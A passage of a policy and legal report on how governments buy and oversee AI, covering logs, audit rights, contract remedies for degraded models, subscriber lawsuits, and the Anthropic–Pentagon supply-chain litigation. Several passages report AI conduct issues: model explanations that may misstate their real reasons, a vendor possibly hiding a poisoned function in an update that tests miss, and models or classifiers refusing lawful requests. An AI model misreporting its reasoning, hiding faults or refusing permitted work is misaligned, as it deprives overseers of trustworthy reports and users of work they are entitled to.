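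Some of these items are much stronger evidence than others. Ordinary software can record a tool call or document retrieval as it happens, and an auditor can compare the record with the email server or the original page. An explanation of why the system made a decision usually comes from the model, and it may leave out what influenced the result. Pub K Group, a publisher of news on government contracts, notes studies have found that reasoning traces "do not necessarily relate to the final output". It concludes that the traces probably can't replace the independent judgment that federal officials must document when they choose a winning bid.

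A buyer should therefore treat a model's explanation as a starting point for its own checks. Suppose the recruitment agent's stated reason for ranking an applicant low is lack of experience, but the employer suspects that the real reason was the applicant's university. The employer can change only the university on the application and rerun the ranking several times. If the applicant reliably ranks higher, the explanation was at best incomplete.

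Even a reliable log covers only the tools that somebody has set up to record, so an agent that gains a web browser may start taking actions that the log misses. An update can also change the log's format or drop a field without anyone noticing. The contract should list the fields and require the vendor to keep them through every update. It should also require the vendor to send the buyer a copy of the log as the agent works, so that the vendor can't alter the record later. According to the Coalition, integrators can't compel developers to disclose intermediate steps. Integrators can still log the tool calls that pass through their own software, and these are more useful evidence than the intermediate steps.

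The buyer also has to decide how long to keep the logs. The March draft required contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. A rejected applicant may complain much later, and a slow change in an agent's behaviour may take a year to notice. It would make more sense to keep logs for as long as an affected person can bring a claim, with stricter limits on who can read them.

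### Audits and incident reports

GSA's March draft gave agencies a modest audit right. The contractor had to supply commercial documents on request, but only existing ones. These included descriptions of how the system makes decisions, its known biases, its performance and the methods used to test it for bias. Crowell & Moring reports that the June draft exempted trade secrets from these duties. According to Will, the final clause still lets the government ask for documents and testing methods tied to the administration's "unbiased AI principles", though GSA removed the list of principles itself.

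Such documents describe the product, so they help an agency decide whether it bought a suitable one. The agency needs logs and case files to find out how staff used it last month. A useful audit clause would list the records the agency can sample and specify how quickly the vendor must produce them, who pays, and whether the audit right extends to the vendor's suppliers.

Trade-secret exemptions also need a limit. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes an Idaho case in which a state agency refused to disclose the formula it used to allocate benefits, saying it was a vendor's trade secret. A vendor has a fair claim to keep its weights and source code private, but a much weaker claim to withhold the log of what its system did to one person's benefits.

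With incident reports, by contrast, the vendor has to come forward first. Under the March draft, the contractor had 72 hours after discovering a confirmed or suspected incident to tell the contracting officer and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It then had to give daily updates until it had resolved the problem. If FedRAMP's incident procedures conflicted with the contract, FedRAMP's applied.

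This regime is strict about data breaches but fits other failures badly. If the benefits assistant starts telling eligible people that they don't qualify, the contractor could reasonably decide that no incident has occurred, because nobody has broken into the system. A buyer can fix this by defining an AI incident separately, for instance as an unauthorised action by an agent or a run of wrong answers that affected people's payments. The buyer's staff also need a way to report such failures, because a contractor that can't read the prompts may never discover them.

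### Whether buyers have the staff to look

All of these rights depend on a negotiated contract. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, found that American cities often acquire AI without one. They and their colleagues interviewed 19 city employees in seven unnamed cities. Some cities sent every software purchase through central IT staff, while others let the police, fire service and schools manage their own.

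Employees described several ways to avoid a formal solicitation, in which a city invites and scores bids. They could buy a cheap tool with a government purchasing card, accept a donation, get a system through a university partnership or use a free product such as ChatGPT. Vendors also added AI features to software the city already had, without telling its staff. In an older case that partly inspired the study, the New Orleans police used predictive software that Palantir had donated. Because the city paid nothing, the usual checks didn't apply, and key city officials and council members didn't know about it.

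Johnson and colleagues conclude that most guidance on buying AI doesn't apply to the majority of acquisitions. Nineteen interviews can show that AI is bought through routes the guidance doesn't cover, and how those routes work, but they can't reliably establish what share of AI comes through them. Whatever the share, an employee who pays by card normally accepts the vendor's standard terms, which are unlikely to include a right to audit.

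Formal contracts have problems too. Kim and Kesari, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, analysed more than 600 state AI contracts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had collected in 2023. The average contract ran for seven years, and the median value was about $1 million. More than four in five came through one cooperative programme, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. If those terms lack an audit clause, the omission can spread to dozens of governments at once, although a good clause would spread just as easily.

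To study what contracts contain, they used a separate set of 215 from California, Florida and Utah. They classified 3,771 provisions and found that 77% were standard boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, which included audit rights and reporting duties, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These are shares of provisions, so they don't show how many contracts lacked an audit right. The 5.3% comes to about 200 provisions, slightly less than one per contract. Most contracts might have had one each, or a few might have had many and the rest none.

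Michigan's experience suggests that assigning someone to check a system may matter more than having an audit clause. The state's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015. Kim and Kesari blame a contract with no meaningful provision for independent audits. But they put the system's false-positive rate at 93%, so a check of 20 accusations would have found about 19 false ones. The state could probably have run that check from its own claim files, without any special right against the vendor, if it had given someone the job.

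The federal government has more specialists, but it also seems to have trouble checking contracts after it signs them. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), which drew on interviews with experts in and outside government, found that agencies had limited capacity to evaluate AI vendors and that procurement processes didn't typically allow for continuous monitoring after an award. Conditions have probably worsened since. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, argues that the department widened its power to waive testing and contracting rules while retirements, buyouts and job cuts shrank its procurement workforce. Granting waivers takes judgment, so the department needs more experienced staff at a time when it is losing them.

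Little evidence exists on how often buyers use their audit rights. If few do, a long list of rights may do some harm, because managers and the public will assume that somebody is checking. Vendors will also learn which buyers never use their rights. A small buyer would do better to negotiate two or three rights that it has the staff to use, and to have the records delivered every month without a request. It can also limit the work to the systems that matter most. San José's privacy office approves low-risk purchases quickly and saves its impact assessments for high-risk ones, using existing staff and no separate budget.

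Regular checks can take fairly little staff time. Suppose the city wants to know whether caseworkers review the refusals its assistant recommends. If they skip 2% of the reviews, a random sample of 150 refusals has about a 95% chance of including at least one that nobody reviewed. At ten minutes a file, checking the sample would take 25 hours, which one employee could do every quarter.

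## What can a buyer do when a changed system falls short?

Suppose the city's benefits assistant answered 96% of its test questions correctly at acceptance, and an update has lowered that to 90%. The city mainly wants accuracy restored, so it will usually try remedies that keep the service running before it ends the contract or claims money. Remedies that cost the vendor more generally require more proof from the buyer.

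### From a complaint to a claim for damages

The usual first step is notice and cure, in which the city describes the failure to the vendor in writing and the vendor gets a fixed period, often 30 days, to fix it. For the notice, the city needs only some examples of wrong answers and the contract term it thinks the vendor has broken. It should still describe the failure carefully, because if it later terminates the contract over a fault the notice left out, the vendor can argue that it never had a chance to fix that fault. The contract should also define a cure, ideally as passing a retest. Otherwise the vendor could edit the system prompt, declare the problem solved, and get another 30 days when the fault returns.

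Rolling back to the earlier version is often the quickest fix. To demand a rollback, the city has to show that the old version did better and that the vendor can still run it. Vendors sometimes roll back without being asked. In August 2025, an upgrade to the software that runs Anthropic's models degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, and the company reversed it, as Willison explains in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. A buyer is in a weaker position if it is the only customer that dislikes an update to a shared service. A contractual right to rollback is more realistic for a snapshot the developer still offers, or for something the vendor sets up separately for each buyer, such as the system prompt.

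To claim a service credit, the city has to show that a measure named in the contract fell below the agreed level. The main advantage is that the city doesn't have to prove it lost money. An availability measure doesn't count wrong answers, so the city could negotiate a credit for quality, such as 5% off the monthly fee for each percentage point below the minimum score. It should also check whether the contract makes credits the "sole and exclusive remedy", since that phrase could stop it from claiming anything more for the same failure.

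Suspension means the buyer stops using the system while the vendor repairs it. A private buyer can usually do this whenever it likes, so the dispute will be about whether it still has to pay. The city can withhold the fee only for a failure that justifies non-payment under the contract. If it withholds the fee for any other reason, it may itself be in breach.

A buyer with a right to refuse a successor model has to show before the evaluation window closes that the successor fails the agreed test. It also needs another system to use if the provider is about to retire the old model. Law Zava recommends that buyers negotiate export rights when they sign the contract and keep a "warm fallback", a second system that is ready to take over.

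To terminate for cause, the city generally has to prove a material breach, one serious enough to deprive it of much of what it paid for, and show that the vendor didn't cure it in time. If the city terminates without good cause, it may owe the vendor damages. Termination for convenience requires no proof of breach, but the city may lose prepaid fees or owe a charge. If the city's evidence is weak and the contract allows termination for convenience, it should probably use that right.

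Damages require the most proof. The city must show that the vendor broke a term, that the breach caused a loss, and how large the loss was. It must also have taken reasonable steps to limit the loss. If staff recheck 3,000 answers at $12 each, the city has a clear claim for $36,000. Residents who missed a benefit because of a wrong answer may have lost far more, but the city normally can't recover their losses under its own contract. The city can deal with this in advance by including a term that requires the vendor to pay for finding and correcting the affected cases.

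### Why breach is hard to prove

A screenshot of a wrong answer proves little, because the city accepted an assistant that was already wrong 4% of the time. Some faults are also too rare to show up clearly in a modest test. When Anthropic's routing error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, a test of 500 prompts would have included four misrouted requests on average. Vendors also have some reason to be sceptical, since Willison notes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

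The vendor may also attribute the problem to an intended feature. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that, as users complained about Anthropic's coding tool that spring, the head of the product, Boris Cherny, responded to some of the criticism by pointing to "adaptive thinking", a feature introduced in February that let the model vary how much it reasoned. Later in April, Anthropic traced the problems to three changes of its own. Until then, a customer could not have told from outside whether it was seeing a fault or an intended feature. In another article that month, Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". An expert's opinion carries some weight, but a court would want to know which tasks the tool used to complete and how often it now failed.

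Once the vendor has withdrawn the old version, the only evidence of its performance is whatever records somebody saved. If the contract doesn't set a minimum level of performance, the city may be able to prove that the assistant got worse but not that the vendor broke the contract.

Many contract terms require only that the contractor make an effort, as GSA's accuracy standard does. Under such a term, an agency that measures a fall in accuracy from 96% to 90% also has to show that the contractor was careless, for example by releasing the update without testing it. Most of the evidence for this is in the contractor's files, though the contractor's notice of a harmful change should contain some of it.

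### A vague clause and a testable one

A buyer can avoid much of this difficulty when it writes the contract. Law Zava's advice is to put first the terms that connect a promised right to something the buyer can test. Here is a typical vague clause, invented for illustration:

> The supplier shall use reasonable efforts to maintain the quality of the service and shall promptly address any material degradation.

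If the city complains under this clause, the vendor can reply that it made an effort, that quality includes speed (which has improved), that six percentage points aren't material, and that three months is prompt for a problem of this kind. The following version leaves much less to argue about:

> The service shall answer at least 465 of the 500 questions in Schedule 3 correctly, as marked under that schedule. If it scores lower on two days in the same week, the supplier shall restore a passing score within five working days. Until it does, the buyer shall pay only 70% of the monthly fee. If the service still fails after 20 working days, the buyer may terminate and recover any fees it has paid in advance.

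The assistant scored 480 at acceptance, so the limit of 465 leaves some room for ordinary variation. A city that wants to catch smaller declines needs a test with more questions. After the update, the assistant scores 450 on Monday and 447 on Thursday. The vendor is now in breach and has a deadline to meet, and the city's bill is reduced. The city doesn't have to find out what the vendor changed or whether the vendor was careless.

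The city can use the stored acceptance results if the vendor argues that the questions are unfair or that the markers have become stricter. It can answer the first objection with the 480 correct answers the same service gave at acceptance, and the second by having the markers re-mark a sample of the old answers mixed in with new ones. The city therefore has to keep the full answers, not only the score, together with the date, model name and settings. Both sides should hold a copy from the day of acceptance, so that neither can later accuse the other of editing it.

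The vendor will reasonably want an exception for failures that the city causes, such as by leaving an outdated guide in the document store. The simplest solution is to run the test on a copy of the documents saved at acceptance, if the product allows it. Disputes over who caused a failure can also arise under GSA's clause. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how somebody configures the model. An agency that has followed the written guidance is in a much better position if the contractor blames the agency's settings.

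### Remedies under GSA's clause

Holland & Knight (2026) warned that contractors that broke the clause in the June 2026 draft risked suspension of the AI system, termination for cause and liability for decommissioning costs. GSA kept all three remedies in the final text but changed their terms.

The final clause made it easier for agencies to suspend a model. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that there had to be a performance issue. The final clause, as Will quotes it, lets the government suspend use of the model "at any time". An agency that notices a sudden change can therefore switch the model off before collecting evidence. This is the agency's fastest remedy, but the agency also loses the use of the system, and the order should state whether the agency pays during a suspension.

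The contractor must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. This duty is separate from the seven-day notice of a harmful change, although failing to send that notice could itself be a material violation. Reporting a violation makes the agency's case much easier to prove, so some contractors will be tempted to decide that a violation wasn't material.

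Crowell & Moring reports that the June draft required the government to give written notice and a chance to cure before terminating for cause. An agency should check whether its contract has this step and, if so, follow it closely. Under the standard terms for federal commercial purchases, an unjustified termination for cause counts as a termination for convenience, so the agency must pay for the work done and some of the contractor's costs.

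Decommissioning costs are the costs of taking the system out of use, such as exporting records and disconnecting the model from other software. The March draft made the contractor pay "reasonable decommissioning costs", according to LexBlog. After a termination for cause, the final clause caps the contractor's liability for these costs at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order. On a $2 million order the cap is $500,000, so if decommissioning costs $800,000, the agency pays at least $300,000.

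The cap depends on the price of the order, not on how hard the system is to remove. If removal costs the same $800,000, a contractor with a $4 million order could owe the full amount, while one with a $400,000 order could owe only $100,000. An agency is therefore least protected when it buys a cheap assistant and connects it to many of its systems. If a developer offers its model at a token price to win government customers, 25% of the order could be almost nothing. An agency should estimate the cost of removal before it places such an order. The order should also state whether the 25% applies to its full value or to the amount spent so far. If the agency has spent $600,000 of a $2 million order, the cap would be $500,000 under the first reading and $150,000 under the second.

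A cap still seems reasonable, because an integrator can price a liability limited to $500,000 but might not bid if it were unlimited. The cap applies only to decommissioning costs, so the rest of the contract governs other claims for damages.

### Disclaimers, caps and the integrator's gap

A disclaimer removes promises that the law might otherwise read into a contract, such as the promise that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose. Under "as is" terms like Anthropic's, a customer may have no promise from the vendor that the system's answers won't get worse.

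A liability cap limits how much the vendor pays once the customer has proved a breach. Technology companies commonly set the cap at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and usually exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Under such terms, a company that spends $40,000 a year on a model and loses $2 million in sales because of a bad update might recover a small part of the $40,000, or nothing.

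The two kinds of term cause particular trouble when an integrator sits between the buyer and the developer. Suppose the city pays an integrator $500,000 a year for the benefits assistant, and the integrator pays a developer $60,000 a year for the model inside it. Each contract caps liability at one year's fees. The developer's update makes the assistant fail its test, and the city proves direct losses of $300,000.

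The integrator owes the city all $300,000, because that is below its cap. It can recover at most $60,000 from the developer, so it loses at least $240,000. If the developer supplied the model "as is", the developer may not have broken any promise. The integrator would then bear the whole $300,000 for a change it didn't make and perhaps couldn't have prevented.

This also matters to the city, because a small integrator may not have $300,000, and a claim against an insolvent company is worth very little. The city can ask the integrator to carry insurance that covers AI failures, and it should read the policy's exclusions. It can also require a second model that has already passed the test, so the integrator can switch before the losses grow. For a large purchase, asking the developer for a direct promise may be worthwhile, though the developer would probably refuse most cities.

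GSA's clause doesn't close this gap. It can pass the same duties down to the developer, but it doesn't raise the liability cap in the developer's contract with the integrator. An integrator that runs its own copy of an open-weight model usually has nobody to claim against, because open licences typically disclaim all warranties.

### Lawsuits over altered AI services

No court appears to have decided whether a vendor breached a contract by letting an AI model get worse. The closest cases, proposed class actions by individual subscribers, are at an early stage. Disputes between businesses may well end in arbitration or a private settlement, which would leave no public ruling.

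The closest match is a complaint that Isabelo Pascual filed against Anthropic in a federal court in California. *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (Drecksler, 2026) reports his allegation that the company charged full fees for a worse service between 4 March and 6 May 2026. He relies partly on faults that Anthropic had acknowledged in its coding tool, and partly on a 26 March rule that used up subscribers' allowances faster at busy times. Anthropic reset usage limits, and on 6 May it raised them and dropped the rule, but according to the complaint it refunded nobody for the earlier weeks. Anthropic's own account of the faults should make it much easier to prove that the service declined. Pascual would still have to show that the company had promised something better, and how much less the service was worth.

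In a similar suit, two Perplexity users claim that the AI search company sold them fixed-term subscriptions and then "dramatically" reduced the service partway through the term without notice, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*.

A court has ruled on some of the claims in *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), which concerns how much use subscribers got, not the quality of the answers. Anthropic advertised its $100 and $200 Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its cheaper Pro plan. The multiples applied to each five-hour session, but Anthropic also set weekly limits. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one model, the two plans gave only 3.5 and 6 times Pro's weekly usage. Anthropic argued that subscribers were ignoring the wording of its promises, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

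Magistrate Judge Alex Tse's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), issued on 6 November, found the advertising plausibly misleading because customers paid by the month and could reasonably expect the multiples to apply to the month. Constantin's *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (2026) reports that the claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation can go ahead, but that Tse rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. The ruling assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) points out that the ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic misled anyone. The plaintiffs had until 2 December to amend the claims that failed.

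The ruling gives other buyers a modest reason to put numbers in a contract. The plaintiffs could compare a promised 20 with a calculated 6, which a subscriber who says only that a model seems less clever can't do. The order also shows why an organisation shouldn't count on consumer law. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under one California consumer statute because Kahn hadn't given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. A city or a bank couldn't show that, so it would have to rely mainly on the terms it had negotiated.

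## What happens when buyer and vendor disagree over permitted uses?

A buyer and a vendor can also disagree about what the buyer may do with a system that works well. The best-documented dispute is between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the government now also calls the Department of War. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and the department excluded the company from its supply chain as a security risk. One federal court has since ruled that the government acted illegally, but another has upheld an exclusion under a different statute. Much of the argument in both courts was about Anthropic's ability to change Claude by training new versions.

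### Anthropic's two limits

Judge Rita Lin set out the mostly undisputed history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July it signed its own agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its ordinary one. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack their targets without human control.

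Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It couldn't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

In autumn 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these in emails to the department, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. A more reliable model might remove the second objection, but the first would remain until the law changed.

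On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In an AI strategy memo, he gave the department 180 days, until about 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

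Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later found the threats inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

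Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had already offered several times to help it move to another vendor.

### The exclusion

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that ban. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products.

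Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, wrote the four-page risk assessment. He argued that Anthropic's restrictions would give the company an "operational veto", and that it could disable Claude or alter the model's behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Two incidents contributed to his distrust. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports connected the questioning to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic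 suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close", which complicates his case.

### Four rulings in two courts

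Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because, according to the law firm Jones Walker, the two statutes required it to split the case. In an ordinary trial court in California, it challenged the orders of 27 February and the designation under section 3252, an older law on defence procurement. Congress has assigned challenges under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

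| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Temporarily blocked both February orders and the section 3252 designation | Agencies could use Claude again, but nobody had to buy it |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case | The Pentagon could keep removing Claude |
| 27 August | California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims | The section 3252 designation fell |
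| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one | The Pentagon's exclusion stayed in force |

The two early rulings were provisional. In April, the D.C. Circuit judges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) weighed the harm to each side without deciding who was right. They found that Anthropic mainly risked losing money, while a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a conflict. They also thought Anthropic had raised substantial challenges, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

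The final results differed largely because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert the system. Lin read this as a law against covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and she found that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

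Section 4713 is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the September opinion, it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

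Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should also mean something deceptive and subversive, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

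The majority's reading fits the text's "any person" better, and Henderson's fits the neighbouring verbs. The majority's reading is much broader, however, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The main protection for those developers would then be the secretary's duty to consider less intrusive measures, but the majority let him make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude.

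### The conflict over speech and notice

The statutes don't explain the whole disagreement, since both courts also ruled on constitutional claims. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the department had worked with Anthropic under its restrictions for two years without raising a supply-chain concern. The government had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so accepting the term would apparently not have removed the risk.

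The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the department's motive. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The courts were partly judging different acts. Lin's case included the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, both of which attacked the company's politics, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. But both designations relied heavily on Michael's memo, so the difference in scope doesn't fully explain why the courts disagreed.

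Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the government had to give Anthropic its reasons and hear the company's reply before designating it, because nothing was urgent enough to justify skipping that step. The D.C. Circuit held that the need to act quickly allowed the department to give its reasons and hear the reply afterwards. The department had sent its supporting material on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected Anthropic's response on 3 June. The majority thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference. That is doubtful if the original decision rested on a technical mistake, as Lin found, because officials are probably more willing to correct a mistake before they have publicly committed to it.

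On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's judgment (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and appeals courts grant few requests for full-court rehearing.

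### Who controls the next version?

In its April order, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address whether, and how, Anthropic can affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". The answer determines what kind of risk the department faced. A vendor that can still access a model after delivery could switch it off during a battle. Without that access, the vendor could only change how the next version will behave once the customer installs it.

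Anthropic answered that it has no control after delivery. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the California court that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement because it cannot patch it like ordinary software. Cloud companies and the department then test the replacement. The department must approve it, and so decides when a new version goes into use.

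The government's account of the risk changed during the case. Michael warned of "backdoors" in his memo, and on 17 March he declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

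Lin treated the change as evidence that the original reasons were a pretext. She also found the remaining concern too weak to justify the designation. The government had no evidence that its tests would miss a deliberate fault, it controlled when any new version went into use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Many software suppliers could try to hide an unwanted function in an update. In her view, Anthropic differed from them only in that it had questioned the department and argued with it in public.

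The D.C. Circuit majority was less reassured by the same facts. Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A right to reject an update protects a customer less if the customer needs the improvements in it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model might "not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box".

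The majority was right that testing can't rule out a hidden change. If a new version fails on one request in 10,000, a test with 5,000 varied requests has about a 61% chance of missing the failure. A vendor that wanted to hide a fault could make it rarer, or limit it to circumstances testers were unlikely to reproduce.

But the same is true of every developer's models, so this risk alone can't explain why the department excluded one developer and kept the others. The department needs a reason to think Anthropic is more likely than the others to abuse its position. The government pointed to Anthropic's refusal and public criticism. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

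A vendor and a buyer can also see the same update differently. If Anthropic found that Claude sometimes mistook ambulances for military trucks, it might train the next version to refuse to choose targets. The company would regard this as a safety repair, but a commander who had planned around the old version would lose a lawful function because of a supplier's judgment. A similar but much less serious problem arose in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected bad faith.

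A contract can deal with part of this conflict by requiring the vendor to list every change in what the model refuses and to keep the old version available while the buyer tests the new one. It can also specify what happens if the buyer rejects the update. These terms would not have satisfied a department that thought the vendor might lie, but they would help in the more common case where both sides are honest and want different things from the model.

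### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. They had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". OpenAI has published only parts of the agreement, which Tillipman analysed in March 2026.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as disclosed |
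|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits taken from existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Who first interprets the limits | Anthropic wanted to keep the power to enforce them | The department |
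| Technical enforcement | None over deployed models | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon ties its limits on surveillance and weapons to laws and policies "as they exist today". If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, the contract would apparently still hold it to the old one. However, the government could still change how it interprets the existing laws. Its lawyers could later decide that the surveillance laws had always allowed a certain program, and OpenAI would have to argue that they were wrong.

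OpenAI announced amendments on 2 March, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position and some users had begun a boycott. The new text forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the department had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

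Tillipman thinks that "intentionally" could weaken the ban considerably. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign group's contacts, and the result includes profiles of 300 Americans who had exchanged messages with its members. The department could say that the profiles were incidental to its investigation of the foreign group. The contract could prevent this argument by defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or by requiring staff to report and delete them. The published text does neither. The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", might also limit the ban to what the law already forbids.

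OpenAI relies mainly on what it calls its safety stack. It provides the model only through the cloud, controls access, and involves staff with security clearances. It says it can run and update classifiers and check for itself whether the department is keeping to the limits. If this is accurate, OpenAI could block a request during an operation, which Anthropic could not do with a deployed Claude model.

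If a classifier blocked a lawful use, the analyst would get no answer, and any argument about the contract would come later. The department's remedies would then depend on whether the contract treats the block as a fault OpenAI must fix or a choice OpenAI is entitled to make. The published parts of the contract don't settle this.

Hegseth's memo points towards the first reading. Tillipman argues that its instruction to use models free from policy constraints can reasonably cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". But he expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If the government accepts a vendor's safeguards only because the vendor has the best model,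 those safeguards could disappear when a rival catches up.

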